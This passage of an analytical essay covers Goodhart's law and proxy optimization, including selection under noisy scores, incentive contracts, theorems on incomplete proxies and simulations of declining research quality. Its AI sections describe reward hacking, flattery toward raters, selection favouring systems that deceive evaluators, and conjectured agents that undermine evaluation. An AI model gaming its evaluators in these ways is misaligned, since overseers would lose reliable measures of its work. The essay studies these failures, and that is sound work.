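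Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of whatever passes the bar returns to the original average as the bar rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of what passes instead rises without limit.

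Even in the first case, average quality falls back to its original level but not below it. By Price's rule, selection lowers average quality only if the covariance between passing and quality is negative. Here it can't be, because a better loaf needs less luck to pass and so is never less likely to pass than a worse one. Independent error can therefore make selection useless, but it cannot by itself lower average quality, whatever the error's distribution.

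*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality's, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores. So beyond some point, a higher score predicts a worse loaf. But the loaves above that point can still be better on average than one picked at random.

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in language models trained on human ratings. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer, and use its predictions as the score. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original language model, to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. The penalty may not work if the errors are heavy-tailed. A model could behave almost exactly as before but very occasionally produce an output with an extremely high score. Its average score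 could then be arbitrarily high, even though the model had barely drifted and its answers were no better.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the scores looked light-tailed, though the results for one model on random text were ambiguous. Light tails are reassuring only if the errors are also independent of quality, and the researchers think that in practice the errors are not.

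### Errors that depend on quality

Choosing by a score can lower average quality even if the score is right on average at every level of quality. Suppose half of all loaves have quality 3, and a judge always scores them 3. The other half have quality 2, but the judge finds them hard to assess and gives half of them 4 and half 0, which averages to 2. A shop that takes only loaves scoring 4 will then get only loaves of quality 2, while the average across all loaves is 2.5.

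The same scores would raise average quality if the shop bought in proportion to them. The better bakeries would have a weight of 3 and the worse ones an average weight of 2, and average quality would rise to 2.6. So the sign of the covariance depends on both the score and how the evaluator uses it.

Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence of this general kind explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that pushing too hard on a reward model eventually made the true objective worse. Light-tailed, independent errors should not produce that result. Perhaps the outputs with the largest errors also tend to have features that people dislike. Kwa and colleagues leave open other explanations, including that the earlier experiments used reward models with heavier-tailed errors.

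### Selecting the luckiest

Noise can have a different effect when selection goes on for many generations. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) models a population of $N$ young, of which only the $K$ best performers reproduce. Performance is the sum of an inherited value and a random error. Each offspring gets the inherited value plus its own small random change, but not the error.

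In simulations with 100,000 young, allowing fewer individuals to breed sped up improvement only up to a threshold, which depended on the amount of noise. Past the threshold, stricter selection slowed progress because luck decided who bred, and the population kept losing its best inherited values when their carriers scored badly by chance. Talyigás and colleagues call this "selection of the luckiest". It does not require heavy-tailed errors, since the errors in their model had exponential or lighter tails.

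One suggested way to try this in a laboratory is to make microbes swim through a tube and let only a chosen fraction of the best performers reproduce. If progress slowed, a breeder would then do better to keep more of the lower performers.

The inherited value still improves past the threshold, but more slowly. Here too, choosing too strictly by a noisy score loses potential gains but doesn't make things worse than they were at the start.

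### Four ways for a score to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant group four effects, including the regressional effect, under Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975, but people now usually quote his law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In all four effects, the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy collapses under selection or control, so the two diverge by definition, but what happens to the goal itself varies.

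Extremal effects occur when selection pushes into a range where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Redder tomatoes are riper, and therefore sweeter, until they start to rot. Suppose a picker scores fruit by ripeness, $r$, while its sweetness is $r(10-r)$. She starts at $r=2$, where sweetness is 16, and keeps waiting longer for redder fruit. Sweetness rises to 25 at $r=5$, where the inner product in the gradient formula changes sign, and then declines, falling below 16 only after $r$ passes 8. Between 5 and 8, a higher score means less sweetness, but the fruit is still sweeter than when she started.

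In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) liken the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because a system's behaviour can change sharply as it becomes more powerful.

A causal effect occurs when someone acts on the score in a way that bypasses the goal or changes the link between score and goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example, a teacher alters the grades. The pupils have learned no less, but the grades no longer show how much. In an example from AI training by Gao and colleagues, a reward model may learn to reward length because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting by its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

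Only the adversarial effect needs another agent with different goals. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) opens with a famous example from Hanoi in 1902, when French officials offered a bounty for every rat's tail. Residents knowingly exploited the scheme. They delivered thousands of tails while live rats without tails ran about the city, and some bred rats for the money. When the officials ended the bounty, the breeders released their rats and the population surged, leaving the city with a worse rat problem than before.

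Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models. The failures in those experiments therefore probably did not involve such strategies.

### Does proxy failure need anyone to intend it?

John and colleagues argue that cases like Hanoi's are instances of a much more general problem, which they call proxy failure. A "regulator" pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting "agents" according to a proxy. If there are ways to raise the proxy without serving the goal, rewards or selection will eventually favour them. Human agents may look for such ways deliberately, but they can also arise through random mutation.

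One of their examples is pregnancy. In some mammals, including humans, the mother's body at first relied on a hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved a hormone that mimics it. Mothers came to require more of the signal and embryos to produce more, and embryos now make what biologists have described as "heroic" amounts. This escalation required no planning by the embryos. But the example doesn't show whether quality fell. John and colleagues acknowledge that a signal can become inflated and stay informative, and the embryos that survive may be as healthy as ever.

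Addiction is a better example of degradation. According to John and colleagues, the brain uses dopamine as a proxy for value, and an addictive drug raises dopamine without providing the value. The brain connections that lead to drug use get stronger, other activities lose their appeal, and the person's health suffers. These connections are not informed agents, though the people who sell the drug may well understand its effects.

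So John and colleagues are right that proxy failure needs no intention, as field A also shows. But their general argument establishes only that the proxy and the goal diverge, which is what they mean by "failure", and they say that failure need not be complete. A way to raise the proxy without serving the goal leaves quality unchanged unless using it also reduces quality or displaces something better. Whether it does either depends on the particular case, and this determines the sign of the covariance.

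Selecting by an imperfect proxy doesn't always make it a worse guide to quality, although John and colleagues argue that it always creates a pressure that tends to do so. In a class of four pupils with abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, a test might give marks of 2, 1, 3 and 4 respectively. The correlation between marks and ability is 0.8 for the whole class and 1 for the top two, so the test is a better guide among the pupils selected. Still, John and colleagues are mainly concerned with complex systems that keep producing new ways to score well, which a class of four can't do. They say that their hypothesis linking complexity to proxy failure still needs rigorous testing.

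They also describe several things that can keep a proxy aligned with its goal. An animal may be unable to fake a signal that its health directly produces. Selection may also act on the regulator. For example, a sales department that counts phone calls will encourage short, useless calls, but a firm that lets this go on too long may go bankrupt. This last safeguard depends on profit and quality going together, and in the bread market they did not.

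### Whose goal?

Harris's model makes it harder to say what counts as degradation. In it, AI systems design their successors, and people decide how much computing power each line of descendants gets. If that decision depends on a system's real capability plus whatever it gains by deceiving its evaluators, selection favours both capability and deception. Harris thinks it unhelpful here to attribute intentions to the programs, so "deception" need be no more than a trait that gets a system more computing power than its capability alone would. Evaluators end up with more capability but a less reliable way of measuring it, and those who also care about honesty get less of it.

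A similar problem affects John and colleagues' vocabulary. If proxy failure is a mechanical process that needs no intentions, it seems odd to explain it in terms of goals, agents and hacking. It is also unclear whose goal has failed. When someone takes a drug, the dopamine system is arguably working as it always does, and there is a failure only from the whole person's point of view.

John and colleagues anticipate some of this. They say they use human language for non-human systems because it is concise and useful, and that a regulator need not be conscious. A peahen can act *as if* she wanted healthy chicks without having that aim in mind. They also accept that nothing counts as proxy failure until someone has specified a goal. Their example is aspartame, which tastes sweet but provides few calories. The taste for sweetness has then failed as a way of finding energy-rich food, but that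 is what a dieter wants.

The objection therefore applies to the word "failure" more than to the mechanism. To use Price's rule, someone must also choose which quality $q$ stands for, and a different choice can reverse the sign. After one season in field A, the tomatoes are a sixth less sweet, which is a loss for a grower who cares about sweetness, but a grower who wants them for decoration should be pleased with the result.

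## When measured and unmeasured qualities draw on the same resources

Choosing by a score lowers hidden quality only if high scorers tend to have less of it. A common reason is that the measured and hidden qualities draw on the same limited resource. For example, a teacher who spends an hour on the exam syllabus cannot spend that hour on anything else.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discussed a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing in favor of the basic skills tested in standardized exams, and preferred a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if the tests are perfectly accurate.

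Suppose a teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills, $t_1$, and thinking skills, $t_2$. The effort costs her $C(t_1,t_2)$, and she will do some of each without a bonus. The school sees only test results, which depend on $t_1$. The best bonus per unit of measured performance is then

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}.$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are what a little more of each kind of teaching is worth to the school. The double subscripts mark second derivatives of the cost, so $C_{12}$ is how much more effort on one kind of teaching raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. The denominator makes the bonus smaller when the tests are noisy (variance $\sigma^2$) and the teacher dislikes risk ($r$).

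The numerator matters more here. $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is how much thinking-skills teaching she drops for each extra unit of basic-skills teaching, so the numerator is the value of what pupils gain minus the value of what they lose. Suppose an extra unit of basic skills is worth 10, an extra unit of thinking skills is worth 20, and the test is exact. If she drops a quarter of a unit, the best bonus is 5. If she drops half a unit, it is zero. But if teaching one makes the other easier, so that she adds a quarter of a unit, the best bonus rises to 15. Economists call two tasks substitutes when doing more of one makes the other harder, and complements when it makes the other easier.

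Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a home builder is more extreme. The builder is happy to work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and care. The client can measure only whether he finishes on time. Even the smallest bonus for finishing on time makes him put all his hours into speed. If a job done without care is worthless, the best contract includes no bonus.

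Some real contracts fit this. Franchisees of fast-food chains paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of chain-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a manager with such a bonus would pursue this month's sales and neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that someone else owns. These contracts are evidence that firms avoid such bonuses, but they don't show what happens to quality when firms use them.

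The teacher and the builder are fully strategic, since they understand the contract and knowingly choose what to neglect. They hide their actions rather than their talent, because a teacher with any fixed level of talent would respond to the bonus. Quality falls because the same people do different work, not because anyone leaves.

### The same result from optimization alone

Suppose a bakery uses a program that makes small random changes to the staff rota and keeps any change that increases the number of loaves baked. Cleaning and baking draw on the same working hours. Sooner or later a change moves ten minutes from cleaning to baking, and the program keeps the change because the loaf count rises. Repeated changes like this will eventually reduce the cleaning hours to zero, even though the program has no information about cleanliness.

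Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. A person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a machine a proxy that covers only some of them. If the machine raises the proxy to its maximum and the world settles into one state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The proof relies on these assumptions:

- Every attribute uses resources. Formally, a state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the cost $C$ is continuous and rises with each attribute.
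- Every attribute has a floor, and the machine can lower it that far.
- The proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute that it includes.
- Optimization continues until the proxy can go no higher.

Suppose the process had ended with some cleaning still on the rota. Cutting a few minutes of it would free some time, and because the time needed changes smoothly with the amount of work, at least a little more baking would fit. The loaf count would go up, so it could not have been at its maximum.

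The result does not depend on what information the machine has. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the machine as a black box, and their result holds for any algorithm that reaches the maximum. Some economists still assume an informed agent. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an AI agent that divides a fixed capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score. The model assumes that the agent has the information to weigh one against the other, but the rota program produces the same kind of result without that information.

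Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their proxy scores only revenue and engagement. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, and no attribute can go below zero. Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and engagement start at 2 and diversity and well-being at 6, for a total of 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total might rise as high as 20, with all four at 5. At the proxy's maximum, revenue and engagement are each about 7.1, diversity and well-being are zero, and the total is 14.1.

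Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that an attribute can be at its minimum without this being a disaster. If a gardener has five square metres and values each square metre of roses twice as much as one of lawn, she should plant only roses. A proxy that counts only roses then leads to the best possible garden.

They therefore add a second theorem about when optimization must do harm. It uses a condition that the philosopher Sven Neth calls Compactness, which requires that for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that are at least that good is closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If Compactness holds, then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that the minimum possible value of an attribute it omits is low enough.

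### Worse than the best, or worse than before

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that Compactness is both too weak and too strong. His example has two features, such as happiness, $x$, and beauty, $y$. Utility is $x + y$, neither feature can go below zero, and resources limit them to

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is $x$ alone.

| State | $x$ | $y$ | Resources used | Utility |
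|---|---|---|---|---|
| A balanced start | 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| A poorer start | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |
| Utility at its maximum | 3.32 | 3.32 | 20 | 6.64 |

The process ends with no beauty and a utility of about 4.25 wherever it starts. Utility falls from 6 if the world started at (3, 3) and rises slightly from 4 if it started at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why one world gets worse and the other improves.

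What saves the poorer world is the floor. If $y$ could fall to −10, the process would take it there in exchange for less than a tenth of a unit of $x$, and utility would end near −5.7. A reviewer on NeurIPS's page for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) had already read the result this way: an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if some region of the space is arbitrarily bad. (NeurIPS is the machine-learning conference that published the work.)

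Compactness is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower bound. Neth rescales the utility in his example to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks states. The process still takes the same path to the same corner, and the world that started at (3, 3) still ends up worse off. But Compactness now fails, because every state has a utility of at least 0. If the threshold for "good enough" is 0, all feasible states meet it, and without the floors, which Compactness leaves aside, the set of those states extends downward without limit.

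He proposes two replacements. **Minimal Balance** holds if, in every feasible state that maximizes utility, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Maximizing the proxy then cannot lead to the best state. **Actual Balance** holds if some omitted feature is above its floor now, and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the current one. Maximizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than they were.

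Both of Neth's starting points satisfy Minimal Balance, because the best state contains 3.32 units of beauty, but only (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance. In the terms used for the tomatoes, Actual Balance produces degradation of utility as a whole, while Minimal Balance guarantees only a missed opportunity.

Neth finds that maximizing the proxy yields about 2.4 fewer units of utility than the best state from either starting point. Compared with doing nothing, it loses 1.75 units from (3, 3) and gains 0.25 from (2, 2). Someone should be willing to give up as much as 2.4 units to be able to measure beauty and pursue the true utility instead.

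Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. By the earlier theorem, the omitted feature falls to its minimum, and the condition adds only that all such states are worse than the present. It is still useful because it directs attention to how much of the omitted quality there was to lose. Neth thinks there is usually a lot, since the world is at least somewhat well-rounded and things are often the way they are for a reason. That seems fair for a university department that starts counting publications, but not for an AI model whose parameters are still random, since it has no useful qualities to lose. An already capable model that is trained further on a narrow score is more like the department.

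### Tests that cover part of the work

People can't avoid all this by measuring everything, because nobody can test a product in every condition it will meet. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) connects this limit on testing to Akerlof's problem. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had been fitting small cars since 2008 with diesel engines that ran differently during emissions tests. By some reports, a Fiat engine turned off its emission controls after 22 minutes, and the German test lasted 20. The regulators had the cars and could have discovered the truth by driving them differently, but they didn't have time to try every way of driving.

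Buchsbaum and colleagues prove that for any finite test on an unlimited range of cases, there is a product that passes perfectly and gets every other case wrong. This is a worst-case result. A random sample of cases is normally a good guide, as long as the product's maker did not know the sample. Buchsbaum and colleagues therefore suggest fresh tests, or cryptographic methods that let a buyer test a product without showing the seller the test.

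Selection won't necessarily favour a product that performs well only when tested. An evaluator who looks only at test results cannot distinguish an engine that is clean everywhere from one that is clean only for the 20 minutes of the test, and so has no reason to prefer either. Selection can favour the second engine when emissions control shares a budget with other qualities. If controlling emissions on ordinary roads uses up money or power, an engine that does so only during the test will be cheaper or faster. A process that rewards low price or speed will then favour that engine, even if it uses no information about emissions.

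Volkswagen's engineers did know that their devices cheated the emissions test, but Buchsbaum and colleagues add that such behaviour need not be malicious, because people can come to think of the measure as the definition of quality. They also say that diesel cars became a market for lemons, since other makers installed similar devices. However, the spread of a trick is a hidden action. It would be a lemons problem in Akerlof's sense if makers of clean diesels had left the market because they could not get a fair price, and their account includes no evidence that this happened.

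Reward hacking means that an AI earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to encourage. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that this is an unavoidable result of evaluating a complex task with a limited test, whatever the training method.

In their model, a task has $N$ qualities and the evaluators measure $K$ of them, with $K$ smaller than $N$. The AI agent divides a fixed budget of effort among them, and more effort on any quality improves it, with diminishing returns. The designers give quality $i$ a weight of $w_i$, and the evaluation rewards it with a weight of $r_i$. The agent behaves as if its own weight were

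$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if evaluators measure } i\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if they do not.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation, rather than values absorbed from the designers, drives the agent's behaviour. The **distortion index** is $D_i = \tilde w_i/w_i$. Every unmeasured quality has an index of $1-\lambda$, lower than that of any measured quality. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less effort into unmeasured qualities than the designers would want, and that the overall result is worse than the best the budget allows.

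Suppose a model summarizes contracts. Its designers care equally about accuracy, pleasant style and clear warnings about what the summary leaves out, but the evaluators do not score warnings. Let each quality be the square root of the effort spent on it, the budget be 30, and $\lambda$ be one half.

| Quality | Weight to designers | Reward weight | Distortion index | Ideal effort | Agent's effort |
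|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Style | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 10 | 18.2 |
| Warnings | 1 | none | 0.5 | 10 | 2.0 |

The total quality is 8.8, when it could be 9.5. The model neglects warnings and overdoes style, as Wang and Huang would predict. They give flattery as a real example. If raters reward pleasing answers more than the designers would, the agent will put too much effort into pleasing.

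The accuracy row contradicts their claim that a measured quality gets too much effort exactly when its index is above 1. Accuracy has an index of 1.1 but still gets slightly too little effort, because style takes so much of the budget. The correct threshold is the value of one more unit of budget to the agent divided by its value to the designers, about 1.11 here. The index still ranks the qualities correctly when they matter equally and effort improves them all in the same way, but it cannot show by itself which ones get too much effort.

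A quality can therefore be measured and still get too little effort. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a starker example, a restaurant's AI agent whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. The agent has accurate data on both, but for some ways of combining them, its best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

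### What the proof assumes about behaviour

Wang and Huang's proof assumes that the agent's effort is the exact solution to a maximization problem with the weights given above. They call this the Behavioral Regularity Assumption. It is much stronger than one of the axioms they present as undeniable to any alignment researcher, that the agent's effort responds to how the evaluation works. That axiom is hard to deny, since training would otherwise be useless.

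The result follows mostly from the weights. They give every unmeasured quality the lowest weight relative to its importance, so an agent that maximizes with them will neglect those qualities. A model could respond to evaluation in other ways. If it had effort to spare, for example, it might do more of what evaluators reward and leave the rest as it was.

Their defence is that the agent only has to behave *as if* it were maximizing something, a position the economist Milton Friedman made famous in 1953. A billiards player can be treated as solving equations if the equations predict the shots. This defence suits a blind process well because it requires only dependence, the weakest grade of knowing. The agent need not represent its evaluators or the qualities they miss.

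However, an "as if" assumption must be justified by its predictions, and Wang and Huang report no experiment. They propose checking whether an agent's choices under different budgets and prices satisfy a consistency test from consumer theory. Passing the test would show that *some* objective fits the choices, but not that this objective has the particular weights the proof needs.

The way they measure $\lambda$ causes more trouble. They define it by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. If training has taught a model to flatter everyone in the same way, whether or not anyone is scoring it, the comparison finds no difference, so $\lambda$ is zero and the formula predicts ideal behaviour. This measure would detect an agent that tells tests from real use and acts accordingly, but miss a habit that blind selection has built in. The theorem might still describe the flattering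 model if researchers estimated $\lambda$ another way, such as by comparing models before and after training.

Even granting the assumption, Wang and Huang's proof compares the agent with an ideal rather than with its own past, so it establishes what Neth calls a missed opportunity but not a loss. For example, a summarizing model that had spent one unit of effort on each quality before training would improve on all three by moving to 9.8, 18.2 and 2.0.

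Wang and Huang also claim that the problem gets worse as agents use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. With $T$ tools there are $T(T-1)/2$ pairs, so the number of qualities grows roughly with the square of $T$. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities that evaluators measure tends to zero. This part is sound, but their conclusion that distortion grows without limit does not follow, even in their own model.

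To see why, suppose a third of all pairs of tools matter, and evaluators measure two qualities per tool and reward each at its true weight. Everything else is the same as in the summarizing example.

| Tools | Qualities | Measured | Share measured | Loss compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 20 | 80% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 1,750 | 200 | 11% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 167,500 | 2,000 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

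The loss rises and then falls as evaluators measure fewer qualities. When they measure almost nothing, evaluation hardly affects how the agent divides its effort, and the rest of its motivation is assumed to match the designers' values in the right proportions. The loss would keep growing if evaluators put more and more reward on the few qualities they still measured. They may well do this, but it is an extra assumption.

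Wang and Huang also count a single overall score as measuring one quality, however much goes into it. But a single score that added up all the qualities using the designers' weights would leave nothing out. Neglect arises when something the designers care about affects the score too little, and the number of figures on the report card does not determine whether this happens.

### Conjectures about stronger agents

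Everything above treats the evaluation as fixed. Wang and Huang also consider agents that weaken the evaluation, but they state that this part is conjecture.

The argument assumes that evaluation covers no more, and perhaps less, as agents become more capable. This can happen without agents acting strategically. A programmer can check ten lines of code properly but will probably skim ten thousand, even if the author wants her to find every fault. The assumption is plausible if the evaluator stays the same while the work gets longer and more intricate, but less so if evaluators also improve or if more capable agents produce work that is easier to check.

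Wang and Huang then add agents that can spend part of their budget on making evaluation harder. They conjecture that below some threshold of capability, agents put all their effort into the work, because the first units of effort there are so productive. Above the threshold, returns to honest work would have diminished so far that agents gain more by undermining the evaluation. If the change is sharp enough, a more capable agent could leave its designers worse off than a weaker one would. Their argument for the threshold is incomplete, because they have not shown in general that the advantage of undermining grows steadily with capability.

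Only the assumption about coverage concerns blind selection. The threshold concerns an agent that acts on its evaluators' weaknesses, or behaves as if it did, so evidence that long outputs are hard to check would not support the threshold.

### When neglect does not follow

In the bakery, dirty ovens might burn the bread. A rota with no cleaning would then produce fewer loaves, and the program would restore the cleaning hours even though it has no information about cleanliness. Up to a point, cleaning would save resources, which breaks the first assumption in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof, that maintaining an omitted attribute always uses resources that would raise the proxy more if used elsewhere.

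The unmeasured quality can improve even as direct effort on it falls. Suppose a teacher moves ten hours from discussing science, which the exam ignores, to teaching reading, which it covers. If the ten hours of discussion would have raised her pupils' understanding of science by 4 points, but better reading raises it by 5, they understand more science than before. Wang and Huang say that such links between qualities weaken the distortion without removing it. That may be right compared with an ideal teacher, who would also take the links into account, but the pupils still understand science better than they would have with last year's lessons.

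Slack in the budget also helps. Neth's world at (2, 2) uses only 8 of its 20 units of resources. A process that increases $x$ and leaves $y$ alone for as long as it can will reach (4, 2), where utility is 6. Up to that point, its steps raise the score without affecting beauty, so the inner product between the gradients of score and beauty is zero. After that, it can increase $x$ only by reducing $y$, and the inner product turns negative. Gaining the last quarter of a unit of $x$ requires giving up both remaining units of $y$. Wang and Huang's model has no such slack, because every unit of effort improves something the agent values, so the agent always uses its whole budget.

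An incomplete proxy can be safe when there are only finitely many options. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems that Skalse and colleagues published in 2022. A proxy is "unhackable" if no switch from one policy to another raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. When policies vary continuously, the only unhackable proxies are trivial ones and those that rank all policies as the true reward does. When the list of policies is finite, at least one other proxy is also unhackable, except in a special case. For example, a bakery with only three possible rotas can safely count loaves if the rota that produces the most is also the best overall and the one that produces the fewest is the worst. Gradient descent is closer to the continuous case because it adjusts parameters by tiny amounts.

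Optimization can also stop early. Suppose Neth's world starts at (2, 4), which uses all 20 units and has a utility of 6. Raising $x$ now means giving up $y$ from the beginning, but the exchange is a good one at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this by an attribute's *sensitivity*, the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it:

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}.$$

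At (2, 4), the sensitivity of $x$ is four times that of $y$. Utility rises to 6.64 at the balanced point, where the two sensitivities are equal, then falls back to 6 at (4, 2) and to 4.25 at the end. Anyone who stops before (4, 2) therefore has higher utility than at (2, 4).

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and the machine wastes nothing, then small enough improvements in the proxy also improve utility. A person could therefore keep updating the proxy as the sensitivities change. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by limiting the agent instead. Under a mild condition, however little information people give the agent about what they want, some proxy improves on the present if the agent's capabilities are restricted enough. The paper also finds that a sufficiently capable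 agent with a flawed proxy would cause catastrophe.

Neth objects that changing the proxy in this way requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on utility, in which case they would hardly need a proxy. He suggests stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse, then looking for a better proxy. This requires less measurement, but people must still notice the decline. In the example, $x$ rises throughout, from 2 to 4.25, so people can't tell from the score when to stop, and in real cases the harm may appear only long after the optimization that caused it.

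## Selection with no one gaming the score, in simulations and animal breeding

The bakery's rota program neglected cleaning without any information about cleanliness, but it managed only one bakery. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated a whole profession in *The natural selection of bad science*. Their simulated scientists advance by publishing, and the reliability of their publications falls sharply, even though none of them cheats or changes her methods to help her career.

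The simulation was meant to explain why research methods that produce false discoveries persist, even though statisticians have complained about them for decades. Smaldino and McElreath suggest that the methods could persist even if scientists understood the advice and didn't put their careers first. If some habits lead to more papers, people with those habits get the jobs and train students, who pick the habits up. Giraffes' necks got longer through a similar process, without any effort by the giraffes.

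### What a laboratory inherits

The simulation contains 100 laboratories, which test hypotheses and try to publish the results. A laboratory's power, $W$, is its chance of getting a positive result when a hypothesis is true. Its effort, $e$, runs from 1 to 100 and stands for the care it takes. Together they determine its false-positive rate, the chance of a positive result when the hypothesis is false:

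$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1+(1-W)e}.$$

High power is easy to achieve, since a laboratory that declares every hypothesis true will never miss a true one. Avoiding false positives at the same time takes effort, and effort takes time. In each step of the simulation, a laboratory starts a new study with probability

$$h = 1 - 0.2\log_{10} e.$$

One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

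After each step, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest of them. It then picks another ten, and the one that has earned the most credit from its publications founds a new laboratory. The new laboratory inherits its parent's traits, but each trait allowed to evolve has a 1% chance of changing by a small random amount. Each run lasts a million steps, and Smaldino and McElreath averaged 50 runs for each setting.

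Unlike the good bakeries, careful laboratories aren't driven out of business, because closure depends only on age. They leave fewer successors instead, and Price's rule covers both cases.

In the main experiment, power stayed at 0.8 and effort began at 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. Effort then fell steadily and false discoveries came to dominate the literature. The formulas show why. For a single laboratory over 100 steps, they give these averages:

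| Effort | Studies | True findings published | False findings published | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

A laboratory at the lowest effort publishes almost nine times as many papers as one at an effort of 75. Working faster accounts for a factor of only 1.6. The remaining, larger factor comes from false positives, which earn the same credit as real discoveries.

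The table also shows that the number of true findings rises as effort falls, which is an improvement if all that matters is how many are published. But the literature gets worse for a reader who wants to rely on a particular paper, because the chance that its finding is true drops from 64% to 12% and the reader can't tell which papers are right.

Smaldino and McElreath also held effort constant and let power evolve. Power and the false-positive rate both rose to 1, so every study "confirmed" its hypothesis. They consider this unrealistic, partly because journals can check some aspects of power. But the main experiment already assumes that someone keeps power respectable, and research still gets worse because effort falls instead.

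No laboratory in the simulation has any information about its own false-positive rate, so the result requires only dependence, the weakest grade of knowing. This shows that strategy is unnecessary under the model's assumptions. Smaldino and McElreath expect the result to hold if either negative results are harder to publish or less effort means more output. They published the code but did not report a full analysis of how the result varies with the model's settings.

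### Punishing findings that fail

Smaldino and McElreath added the obvious remedy, having laboratories replicate each other's work, under conditions that favored it. Journals published every replication attempt, whatever the result, and an attempt earned half as much credit as a new discovery. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had earned for that finding.

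Effort still fell to its lowest level, though more slowly when a quarter or half of all studies were replications.

To find out why, they ran a simpler version without evolution, in which half the laboratories were careful, with an effort of 75, and half were careless, with an effort of 15. With enough replication, the careful laboratories did better on average, but the highest scores still belonged to careless laboratories that nobody had caught.

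Some rough arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose other laboratories test one in ten false findings and expose every one they test. Over 100 steps, a careless laboratory publishes about 14 false findings and has a 23% chance of escaping exposure. Its average score is about −120, compared with −20 for a careful laboratory. But about 11 of 50 careless laboratories will escape exposure, each with about 20 papers, while an unexposed careful laboratory has about eight. If the program picks ten laboratories at random from all 100, the ten will include at least one of these unexposed careless laboratories about 70% of the time, and that one will probably be the parent.

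Choosing only the best of ten therefore matters a great deal. It resembles the "selection of the luckiest" that Talyigás and colleagues found, but the result is worse because the lucky winners here are also careless.

### A second team rewrites the program

The argument rests on a computer program, so it matters whether the program was correct. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports a new version, written from the published description in a different programming language. The programmer looked at the original code only after finishing a first version, and the original researchers joined only later, to discuss the results.

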